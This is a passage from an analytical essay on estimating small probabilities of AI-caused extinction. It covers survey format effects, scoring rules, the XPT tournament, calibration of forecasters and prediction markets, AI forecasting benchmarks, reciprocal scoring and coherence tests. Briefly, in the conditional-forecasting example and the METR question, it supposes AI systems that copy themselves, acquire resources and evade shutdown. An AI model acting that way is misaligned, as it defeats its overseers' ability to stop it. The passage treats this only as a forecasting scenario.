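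The employee's view seems right about the direction, since people who have already worked out a probability have less reason to let the answer format suggest one. Nobody has measured the size of the difference. Until someone does, an expert median of 3% is best read as the answer to a question asked in percentages, and as no more precise than the public's 2% turned out to be.

To find out which format is better, researchers should test the formats on rare events whose probabilities are known. Karger illustrated this by asking his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. When he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The lightning example raised her estimate more than tenfold and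 made it more accurate, whereas a list of known risks lowered the estimates in the public survey. Examples move answers closer to their own probabilities, and whether that helps depends on whether the event's true probability is close to theirs.

Karger also described a larger experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that compared ways of asking about low and middling probabilities. By September 2024 it had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some methods were producing more accurate answers at low probabilities than others. Karger did not say which methods or by how much, and he cautioned that the result might not hold up. In September 2025 the institute still described its work on improving low-probability forecasts as forthcoming. Even a clear result would need a further step before it applied to AI, because the chance of extinction can't be looked up the way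 a death rate from stings can. Karger suggests working up to it through intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time, where a known rate exists but future technology makes it less reliable.

### What the measures register

The table compares how much experts and superforecasters disagree with how much the public's answers differ when the question's format changes. Measures that depend on which figure is right have two rows.

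| Measure | Experts (3%) and superforecasters (0.38%) | Public in percentages (2%) and in odds (1 in 30 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in percentage points | 2.62 | 2.00 |
| Brier score, excess loss | 0.00069 | 0.00040 |
| Log score, excess loss if the higher figure is right | 0.036 | 0.246 |
| Log score, excess loss if the lower figure is right | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Ratio | 7.9 | 600,000 |
| Log-odds distance | 2.1 | 13.3 |
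| Itakura–Saito loss if the higher figure is right | 4.8 | About 600,000 |
| Itakura–Saito loss if the lower figure is right | 1.2 | 12.3 |

The change of format affects the Brier score less than the disagreement between the two groups does. It adds a penalty of 0.0004, one twenty-fifth of the penalty for forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50%. An analyst who looked only at Brier scores would conclude that the public had given about the same answer twice. But against a $1 trillion loss, a 2% risk justifies paying up to $20 billion for complete protection, while a risk of 1 in 30 million justifies about $33,000.

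On the log-odds scale, the format effect is more than six times as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters. The scale measures the shift in answers accurately, but a shift that large makes surveys hard to compare. If one survey asks for percentages and another for odds, most of the difference between their results could come from the format rather than from people's opinions about AI. The Itakura–Saito loss is affected even more, because a single format that produces very low answers can add hundreds of thousands of points to an average.

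The log score falls between these extremes and penalises the two errors unequally. If the true risk is 1 in 30 million, answering 2% raises the expected penalty by 0.020, about as much as answering 60% for an even chance. If the true risk is 2%, answering 1 in 30 million raises it by twelve times as much. A respondent who suspects that the format is distorting her answer therefore has a reason to stay with the higher figure when her forecast will be graded with the log score.

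Pooling has the same problem. The arithmetic mean of the public's two answers is 1%, while averaging their log-odds gives about 1 in 38,000. The arithmetic mean includes any exaggeration caused by the percentage format, and neither average can remove a bias shared by everyone who sees the same format.

The question's format affects some comparisons between risks much less than it affects the probabilities themselves. In percentages, the public's median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times its median for extinction from AI. In odds, it was twice as high, even though each median differed by a factor of more than half a million between the two formats. This suggests that people have a fairly stable sense of how dangers compare, and that the format mainly determines how high or low they place all of them on the probability scale.

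In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks. Karger thinks this may reflect either a general belief about how fragile the world is or a real connection between the risks, and says the data can't distinguish the two. A third possibility is that some people habitually write 1% for "very unlikely" while others write 0.001%. Comparing one person's answers with each other would remove the effect of this habit, unlike comparing answers from different people.

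People's choices about a risk can be steadier than the probabilities they state, and sometimes contradict them. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reports that immediately after a suicide bombing, people judged the risk of another to be lower but behaved more cautiously. In the XPT, according to the post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about the probability of extinction from AI, but both gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among the risks. To do that, they only had to rank the risks and judge where more money would help. A regulator deciding whether a risk is above or below 0.5% needs the probability itself, which can change with the question's format.

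## How accurate forecasters have been at low probabilities

The people who estimated the chance of extinction in the XPT also made forecasts with much nearer deadlines. By the organisers' count, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The resolved questions covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports accuracy in standard deviations but does not name the scoring rule it used. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

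Individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that predicted the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

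A no-change algorithm would have an advantage on unlikely events under the Brier score, because a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Under a log score with no floor, it would come last if even one event it had ruled out occurred. Its good result therefore depends partly on the scoring rule and partly on how few of the unlikely events occurred.

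### An Olympiad gold medal at 2.3%

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, and how much worse the superforecasters scored than the experts if each result counts as a yes-or-no question.

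| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Brier gap | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.12 | 1.32 |

The Olympiad has the smallest Brier gap of the four and the largest log gap. Both groups' probabilities were so far below 100% that their Brier penalties, 0.95 and 0.84, were close to the maximum of 1. The log gap depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts' probability was 3.7 times as high.

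This does not make 2.3% a bad forecast. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of 30 independent events will see at least one happen about half the time. People talk about the Olympiad because the result was surprising, and judging forecasters only by surprising results makes any of them look overconfident.

The gold medal favours the experts by 3.7 to 1 as evidence about which group was better. If no AI system had won gold by then, the result would have favoured the superforecasters by 1.07 to 1. It would take three independent surprises of the same kind to pass 20 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results in the table gives about 65 to 1, but the four are far from independent because they all depended on how fast AI improved between 2022 and 2025. Someone who expected slow progress would have missed all of them.

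On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, so it looks more like a general tendency than special insight into AI.

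The institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust. It found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk. The test would probably have detected a strong relationship but could have missed a modest one. If half the variation in accuracy scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from zero with the hundred or so people who finished the tournament. So far, the near-term record doesn't favor an estimate of 3% for extinction risk from AI over one of 0.38%, or the reverse.

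Some of the questions that resolve in 2030 will test forecasts at lower probabilities. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### What rounding did to 764,448 forecasts

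A much larger set of forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), the working paper behind the 2017 study of rounding, used 764,448 forecasts that 1,718 people made on 288 questions. It examined whether a forecaster who says 3% instead of 4% is adding information.

They divided the probability scale into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores. Because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, they averaged the scores within each question first, so the effective sample was 288. The table shows the percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score.

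| Scale | All forecasters, mean | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal bands (US intelligence, 2015) | 0.7% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.8% | 37.7% | 9.9% |
| Three bands | 10.8% | 219.9% | 51.8% |
| Two bands | 29.2% | 521.4% | 136.1% |

Rounding forecasts into bands reduced the best forecasters' accuracy the most, but much of the superforecasters' mean loss comes from easy questions. If a superforecaster says 1% and the event doesn't happen, her Brier penalty is 0.0001. With two bands, her forecast becomes 25% and the penalty rises to 0.0625, which is 625 times as large. A few questions like this can pull up an average of percentage changes, which is why the medians are much lower.

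The lowest band on the 2015 intelligence scale, "remote", covers 0 to 5%, and rounding replaces every forecast in it with 2.5%. This improved the scores of forecasters as a whole by 2.2% on average and 3.6% at the median, so ordinary forecasters' distinctions between 1%, 2% and 4% did not make their forecasts more accurate. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Rounding made superforecasters' scores 27% worse on average, but only 0.4% worse at the median. None of these changes was statistically significant.

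In the next band up, 5% to 20%, replacing every forecast with 12.5% improved the average score by 20% for all forecasters and by 8% for superforecasters. So even superforecasters were not placing events accurately within this band, which is well above the one that contains most AI risk estimates.

Precision near zero did improve scores in one situation. Friedman and colleagues separated out "lay-ups", forecasts of 5% or less that people made within two weeks of a question's closing. Rounding these to the 2015 scale made superforecasters' scores about 1,077% worse on average and 325% worse at the median. Ordinary forecasters' scores also got worse, by 48% and 27%. When a question asks whether a government will fall by the end of next week and there is no sign of trouble, the chance really is well below 2.5%, and a careful forecaster notices. That skill is useful, but it consists largely of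 seeing that little time is left, so forecasters can't use it on a risk that runs to 2100.

Two features of the tournament limit what it can show about rare events. The organisers left out rare events, so most forecasts near zero probably came later, as evidence mounted against an event. The forecasters were also seldom precise. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that each person used, on average, between 22 and 30 different probabilities in a year. Someone who always answers in multiples of 5% has 21 to choose from, and none of them lies between zero and 5%.

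### Calibration in the lowest bands

A more direct check is to collect all the forecasts near zero and count how often the events happened. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, did this for 108 questions that appeared both on a private platform for superforecasters and on Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can make forecasts. On the open site, forecasts in the lowest band averaged 0.4%, but the events happened 6.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as forecast.

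The 6.5% figure is the most striking calibration result available for forecasts below 1%, but it is less reliable than it looks. The study covers 167,622 forecasts but only 108 questions, and Karvetski does not report how many separate events produced that figure. Hundreds of people may have put the same outcome below 1%, so a single event could account for many of the misses. Many of the forecasters were also casual users, since the average person on the open site forecast fewer than three of the questions.

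The superforecasters' forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points across the whole scale, compared with 6.8 for the open site. Karvetski, whose employer sells the superforecasters' services, concludes that readers can take their probabilities at face value. That seems fair for a forecast of 30%, but an average error of 1.4 points is larger than the gap between 0.1% and 1%, so it doesn't show whether a superforecaster who says 0.1% is right to within a factor of ten.

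Other platforms have the same shortage of events. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) sorted forecasts into bands of 1–5%, 5–10% and so on, but covered only the first 48 questions to resolve. Even if all 48 had received well-calibrated 3% forecasts, only one or two of the events would be expected to happen.

Prediction markets have much more data. Their traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so many readers treat a price of 5 cents as a probability of 5%. The best-known flaw in these prices is the favourite–longshot bias, in which bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a study of more than 20,000 horse races that found this pattern, and warns that a market can be accurate overall but badly calibrated near zero.

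Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found a clear longshot bias in over 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. Cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones returned a small profit. Buyers of contracts below 10 cents made very large average losses, according to a summary of the paper by Whelan and colleagues. At 5 cents, buyers break even before fees if one contract in 20 pays out. If only one in 40 does, the price is double the true probability and buyers lose half their money on average.

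Prices near zero could stay too high even when traders know better, because betting against them earns so little. Suppose a contract on whether an event will happen within a year costs 1 cent, and a trader is sure that the true probability is 0.1%. To bet against the event, she has to put up 99 cents for a 99.9% chance of collecting $1. Her expected gain is 0.9 cents, a return of about 0.9%, and she could earn more in a savings account. If the deadline were 2050, she would have to wait more than twenty years for the same expected gain.

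The bias sometimes runs the other way. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that researchers have found the reverse in American baseball and ice hockey betting, and that the calibration of sports contracts fluctuates as the expiry date approaches instead of improving steadily. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, prices were too high across the whole scale three days after a market opened, according to *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Kalshi with its rival Polymarket, cautions against assuming a single cause, because a taste for risk, misjudged probabilities, unequal information and market rules can each produce a longshot bias.

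Forecasts near zero on the open website were far too low, while prices near zero on Kalshi were too high. Both can be true because anyone can enter a tiny forecast on the website without staking money, so the lowest band collects the people who were most certain, including those who were wrong. A market price needs a buyer, and the people most willing to buy a longshot are those who overrate it. No single correction therefore works for all small probabilities. A reader has reason to lower a 1% exchange price slightly and to raise an anonymous forecaster's 0.4% a good deal.

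### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems could in principle answer enough questions to settle some of the uncertainty about accuracy at low probabilities. Their overall accuracy has risen quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that leading models had better Brier scores than the human crowd on 464 Metaculus questions but did clearly worse than a group of experts. *AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, November 2025) reported a system that equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with superforecasters.

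The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) concludes that several AI systems have likely matched superforecasters, after testing whether each system's score differs from theirs by more than luck would explain. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show at least as large a gap 41% of the time. The p-values for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

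The institute cautioned that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time, because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It also said the results fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

Good Judgment, Karvetski's employer, objected more strongly. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the human scores come from individuals working largely alone in July 2024, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the benchmark had shown it, which suggests the model was mostly copying them.

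The company uses the Federal Reserve's September 2025 decision as an example of what superforecasters add. The superforecasters put the chance of an interest rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. But if the market was at 92%, the cut was only 1.09 times as likely under their forecast as under the market's. One success at 100% does not show that people can safely rule things out.

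The most detailed criticism concerns the market prices that ForecastBench shows participants. For each market question, they see the price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a participant would get by submitting that price, and compared 527 entries with it. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. After allowing for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

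Dominus also shows how much the models depend on the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. An AI system's score on market questions therefore includes a good deal of other people's forecasting. This doesn't refute the parity claim, because the superforecasters saw the prices too.

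About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. These questions give less evidence about accuracy at low probabilities than their number suggests, because copying the price is especially hard to beat there and differences between small probabilities barely change the Brier score. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market where the market was least certain. The institute's post, Good Judgment's reply and Dominus's analysis all omit how often events happened when an AI system gave them less than 5%.

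The benchmark may already contain the data for such a check. Dominus had a shown price and a later price for 3,175 resolved market questions, so roughly 1,500 would have been near 0% or 100%. If 2% of those resolved against the market, there would be about 30 surprises. That would be enough to test the outermost band as a whole, but too few to learn much about forecasts of 0.1% within it.

Overall scores can't show how accurate forecasters are at low probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of parity claims, describes a system that had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster, on two rounds of questions that had already resolved. The difference of 0.003 is about 37 times the expected Brier penalty for confusing 1% with 0.1%. A system could therefore match superforecasters on such a benchmark even if its estimate for every rare event were wrong by a factor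 of ten.

Statistical corrections add to the uncertainty. The system that Stadie and colleagues built adjusts its forecasts to counter the biases of language models, and *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions another that beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, a correction that stretches or shrinks forecasts on the log-odds scale. The Good Judgment Project's winning algorithm applied a similar correction to its pooled human forecasts. If a developer found that multiplying log-odds by 1.5 gave the best scores on ordinary questions, the correction would turn 30% into 22%, a modest change that hundreds of resolved questions could support. It would also turn 1% into 0.1%, a tenfold cut based entirely on a number fitted to questions of a different kind.

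### Where the records run out

The usable evidence covers bands such as 0–5%, 1–5% and 0–10%. The one figure for forecasts below 1% comes from casual users, whose forecasts were badly wrong. An estimate of 2% or 3% for an AI catastrophe falls within a range where researchers have tested people, although mostly on questions that resolved within months. The Good Judgment forecasts were made an average of 72 days before the answer was known, and Karvetski's questions stayed open for an average of 214 days.

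Estimates of 0.1% and lower lie mostly outside that range. They include the superforecasters' estimates for extinction from AI by 2030 and by 2050, the higher of which was 0.03%. If each of the Good Judgment Project's 288 questions had concerned an independent 0.1% risk, the most likely result would have been no events, just as it would have been for one-in-a-million risks.

Using the error measured at a higher probability to correct a much lower forecast gives different results depending on the kind of error. If the open site's gap between 0.4% and 6.5% is a sixteenfold error, a forecast of 0.01% from the same people should become about 0.16%. If it is an error of six percentage points, because a steady share of forecasters misread the question or typed carelessly, the same forecast should become about 6%. The two corrected forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 40, and choosing between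 them would take a record of forecasts around 0.01%.

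## Judging an estimate before the event can resolve

A record of resolved forecasts around 0.01% would take decades to build, and people have to make decisions about AI before then. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check an estimate sooner, such as comparing it with other people's forecasts, the same forecaster's answers to related questions, her later revisions, and events due within a few years.

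### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to reward careful work on questions that nobody can resolve in time. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and split them into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast. Once everyone has answered, the organisers can pay forecasters according to how close their predictions were to that median.

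The reasoning, as summarized in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, they will converge on the most accurate answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if all three give the same death toll from pandemics over the next century. Someone who makes no effort might answer zero, while a quick search gives 100 million and serious modelling gives 500 million. The three could win by all saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach her answer, they can win only by doing it too.

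It is hard to argue that careful people will reach the same answer about AI. After eight weeks of joint work, the estimates of the two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk still differed by more than a factor of 100.

A forecaster who thinks her peers are wrong also has a reason to misreport. In the model Karger and colleagues use, she cares about the truth and the prize, and her best report is a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects the others to report. If her own estimate is 1%, she expects the others to report 0.1%, and she cares equally about the truth and the prize, her best report is 0.55%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, it is 0.19%. They propose recruiting people whose records give the others no reason to suspect bias, but nobody has such a record for probabilities near 0.1%.

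They also consider a forecaster who has found evidence that the other team may have missed. If each of the 50 people on that team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This low chance is reassuring only if whoever finds the evidence can persuade about half the team, because the target is the team's median estimate.

Karger and colleagues suggest basing the prize on the squared distance between a prediction and the other group's median. If that median is 0.3%, predictions of 0.1% and 0.5% earn the same prize, although the first is a third of the median and the second is less than twice the median. Log-odds distance would put the first prediction farther from the median, and it works here because the target is itself a probability.

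### What the experiment found

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether the method makes forecasts less accurate. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Participants gave a central forecast for each and four other points showing the range they expected. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, measured by a version of the Brier score. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided who won prizes.

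The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, with the control group's average set to zero. Lower is better.

| Group | Central forecasts | Whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring and Brier scoring both beat the control group, on central forecasts and across the whole range. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable on central forecasts, but reciprocal scoring did significantly worse than Brier scoring across the whole range. The result on central forecasts is only limited evidence that the methods are equally accurate, because each group's standard error was 0.05. The data can't exclude a real difference of about 0.15, and Brier scoring's whole advantage over the control group was 0.19.

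A more serious limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so people who tried to match them were indirectly trying to predict those outcomes. On extinction questions, neither group's forecasts would be checked against outcomes. The experiment also included no tiny probabilities.

### Does it measure risk or opinion?

The XPT's organisers used the same idea when they paid participants to predict what the superforecasters and experts would say. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who predicted most accurately gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

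Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This need not be evidence for the lower estimates, because predicting opinions well shows knowledge of opinions, and the pattern could arise without any insight into risk. If everyone assumed that others agreed with them, the people closest to the median would predict opinions best, whether or not the median was right.

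The scale used to measure error would then determine who looked worst. If the group's median estimate is 3%, someone who assumes the others share her own estimate of 20% misses by 17 percentage points, and someone who assumes they share his estimate of 0.01% misses by about 3. In log-odds, the first misses by 2.1 and the second by 5.7. A link between low estimates and skill at predicting others would be more convincing if it held on both scales.

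Misjudging what informed people think is still a factual mistake, and someone who makes it may be making others. In their 2022 recommendations, Karger and colleagues cite research showing that skill at predicting peers helps to identify talented forecasters. They also advise treating such measures as imperfect proxies, and trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias or predict something that can be checked. So far the XPT has not provided such evidence, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their long-run risk estimates.

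Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that everyone shares. Members of the public gave a median probability of extinction from AI of 2% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds. If they were scored this way, two groups answering in percentages would probably both estimate about 2%, and two groups answering in odds would probably both estimate about 1 in 30 million. All four groups would earn excellent scores, although at most one of the two estimates could be right.

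### Whether the parts add up

A coherence check compares a forecaster's answers with each other. Karger and colleagues think these checks are especially valuable for events with probabilities near zero, where even careful judges can be erratic. Their example is someone who thinks war in the next three years is less likely than war in one of those years.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%. When asked about causes, she gives 0.05% to an engineered pandemic, 0.04% to loss of control, 0.03% to a nuclear war started by AI, and 0.02% to everything else. These add up to 0.14%, so her total is possible only if some of the causes can occur together. If the causes were independent, overlaps would lower the sum by less than 0.0001 percentage points, far short of the 0.04 needed. She must either believe that one kind of disaster makes the others much more likely,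 or change a number.

Suppose she also says 0.02% by 2030 and 0.01% by 2050. These estimates contradict each other, because any catastrophe by 2030 is also a catastrophe by 2050. We therefore know that at least one is wrong without waiting for the outcome. Changing both to 0.015% would improve her total Brier score whatever happens, though by only five billionths if there is no catastrophe. An analyst who ignored discrepancies smaller than one percentage point would miss the contradiction.

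Answers for different dates can also be consistent with each other but imply something surprising. The table shows the annual risk implied by the XPT medians for extinction from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, assuming the added risk in each period is spread evenly over its years.

| Period | Superforecasters, risk per year | Experts, risk per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 | 200 |
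| 2030–2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 36 |
| 2050–2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 5 |

The superforecasters' figures imply that the yearly risk rises about 120-fold after 2030 and keeps rising after 2050, while the experts' figures imply that it peaks between 2030 and 2050. Both patterns are coherent, but a superforecaster who has no reason to expect the 120-fold jump should revise either the 2030 figure or the later ones.

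Group medians don't have to add up, even when each person's answers do. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half their median of 1% for extinction from any cause. They may assign much of the risk to causes not listed, or the gap may be an effect of taking medians. If three people each give 1% to a different cause and zero to the other two, the median for every cause is zero, while the median total is 1%. Telling these explanations apart requires checking each person's answers.

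Passing a coherence check is little evidence that the estimates are at the right overall level. If the forecaster with the four causes divided all her answers by 1,000, they would still fit together almost exactly as well.

### How far a forecast may swing

A forecaster's revisions can also reveal a mistake. If she expected her next revision to be upward on average, she should already have raised her forecast. The average of her possible next forecasts, q₁, must therefore equal her present one, q₀. It follows that

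average of (q₁ − q₀)² = average of q₁² − q₀².

Adding this up over every later revision cancels the middle terms and leaves the average of the final forecast squared, minus q₀². Once the question resolves, the final forecast is 1 with probability q₀ and 0 otherwise, so its average square is q₀. Therefore

expected total of squared revisions = q₀ − q₀² = q₀(1 − q₀).

If a forecaster updates rationally, the expected sum of squared changes in her probability q equals the expected fall in q(1 − q), even while the question is still open. Once the question resolves, the expected total equals q(1 − q) at her first estimate, however often she revises and whatever she learns. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) built a test of rational updating on this identity.

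For a forecast that starts at 1%, the allowance for movement is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If a forecaster stays at 1% until the deadline and no catastrophe happens, she drops to zero, and the squared change is 0.01² = 0.0001. If the catastrophe happens, she goes to 100%, and the squared change is 0.99² = 0.9801. Weighted by 99% and 1%, these average 0.0099, which equals the allowance.

Suppose she instead jumps to 10% after an alarming news story, returns to 1% a month later, and drops to zero at the deadline. Her squared changes add up to 0.0081 + 0.0081 + 0.0001 = 0.0163, about 1.6 times the allowance. One such episode doesn't show that she is overreacting, because the allowance is an average. But of all the times she reaches 10%, one in ten should end in a catastrophe. If dozens of her forecasts for different risks jump from 1% to 10% and back, and none of the events happens, she is overreacting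 to news.

The same reasoning limits how often large jumps should happen. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 10%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues apply this rule to sceptics who put the risk at 0.1%, and who can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will later rise above 1%.

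The test has little power on a single long-run question. A rational forecaster's total has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times the allowance, so that threshold is a reasonable standard for calling one person irrational. Someone who switches between 1% and 2% every month adds 0.0001 to their total each time and would take 165 years to reach the threshold.

A version based on the log score works faster. It measures each revision by the old forecast's excess log loss, treating the new forecast as true. Under this version, the allowance for a 1% forecast is 0.056, and the monthly switcher reaches 20 times that in about 27 years. Its speed advantage grows as events get rarer. A forecaster who switches between 0.1% and 0.2% uses up the average allowance after 999 revisions under the squared version but after about 23 under the log version.

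Neither version detects a forecaster who never changes her mind. Someone who said 1% in 2022 and ignored all later evidence would be rated perfectly stable.

### Near-term events that should move the estimate

Forecasters can use conditional questions to identify in advance news that ought to change a forecast. The forecaster estimates how likely some near-term event is, and what her long-run forecast would be if it happened. Those two estimates and her current forecast determine what her forecast must be if the event doesn't happen. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her forecast to 28% if so. If not, she must lower it to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%.

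This was the main tool of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. During April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and held moderated video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

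The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

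The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for revealing near-term questions and collected forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the expected effect of learning the answer was to narrow the gap between their estimates by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

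Much of the disagreement was about timing. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 are poorly suited to settling a disagreement about what will happen over centuries.

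### Which question looks most informative

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much learning the answer to each one would change a participant's forecast on average. They used a logarithmic measure because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. This measure is the expected excess log loss of the current forecast, treating the updated forecast as the true probability. The log version of the volatility test uses the same quantity. They then divided it by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question scores about 2% of that maximum.

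The sceptics' best question by this measure was whether, in 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. The second best was whether a panel of superforecasters would then be over 90% sure that a technology capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100. The table uses the sceptics' median answers to calculate the average change each question would produce.

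| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Average change in points | Average change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.09 | 1.31 |
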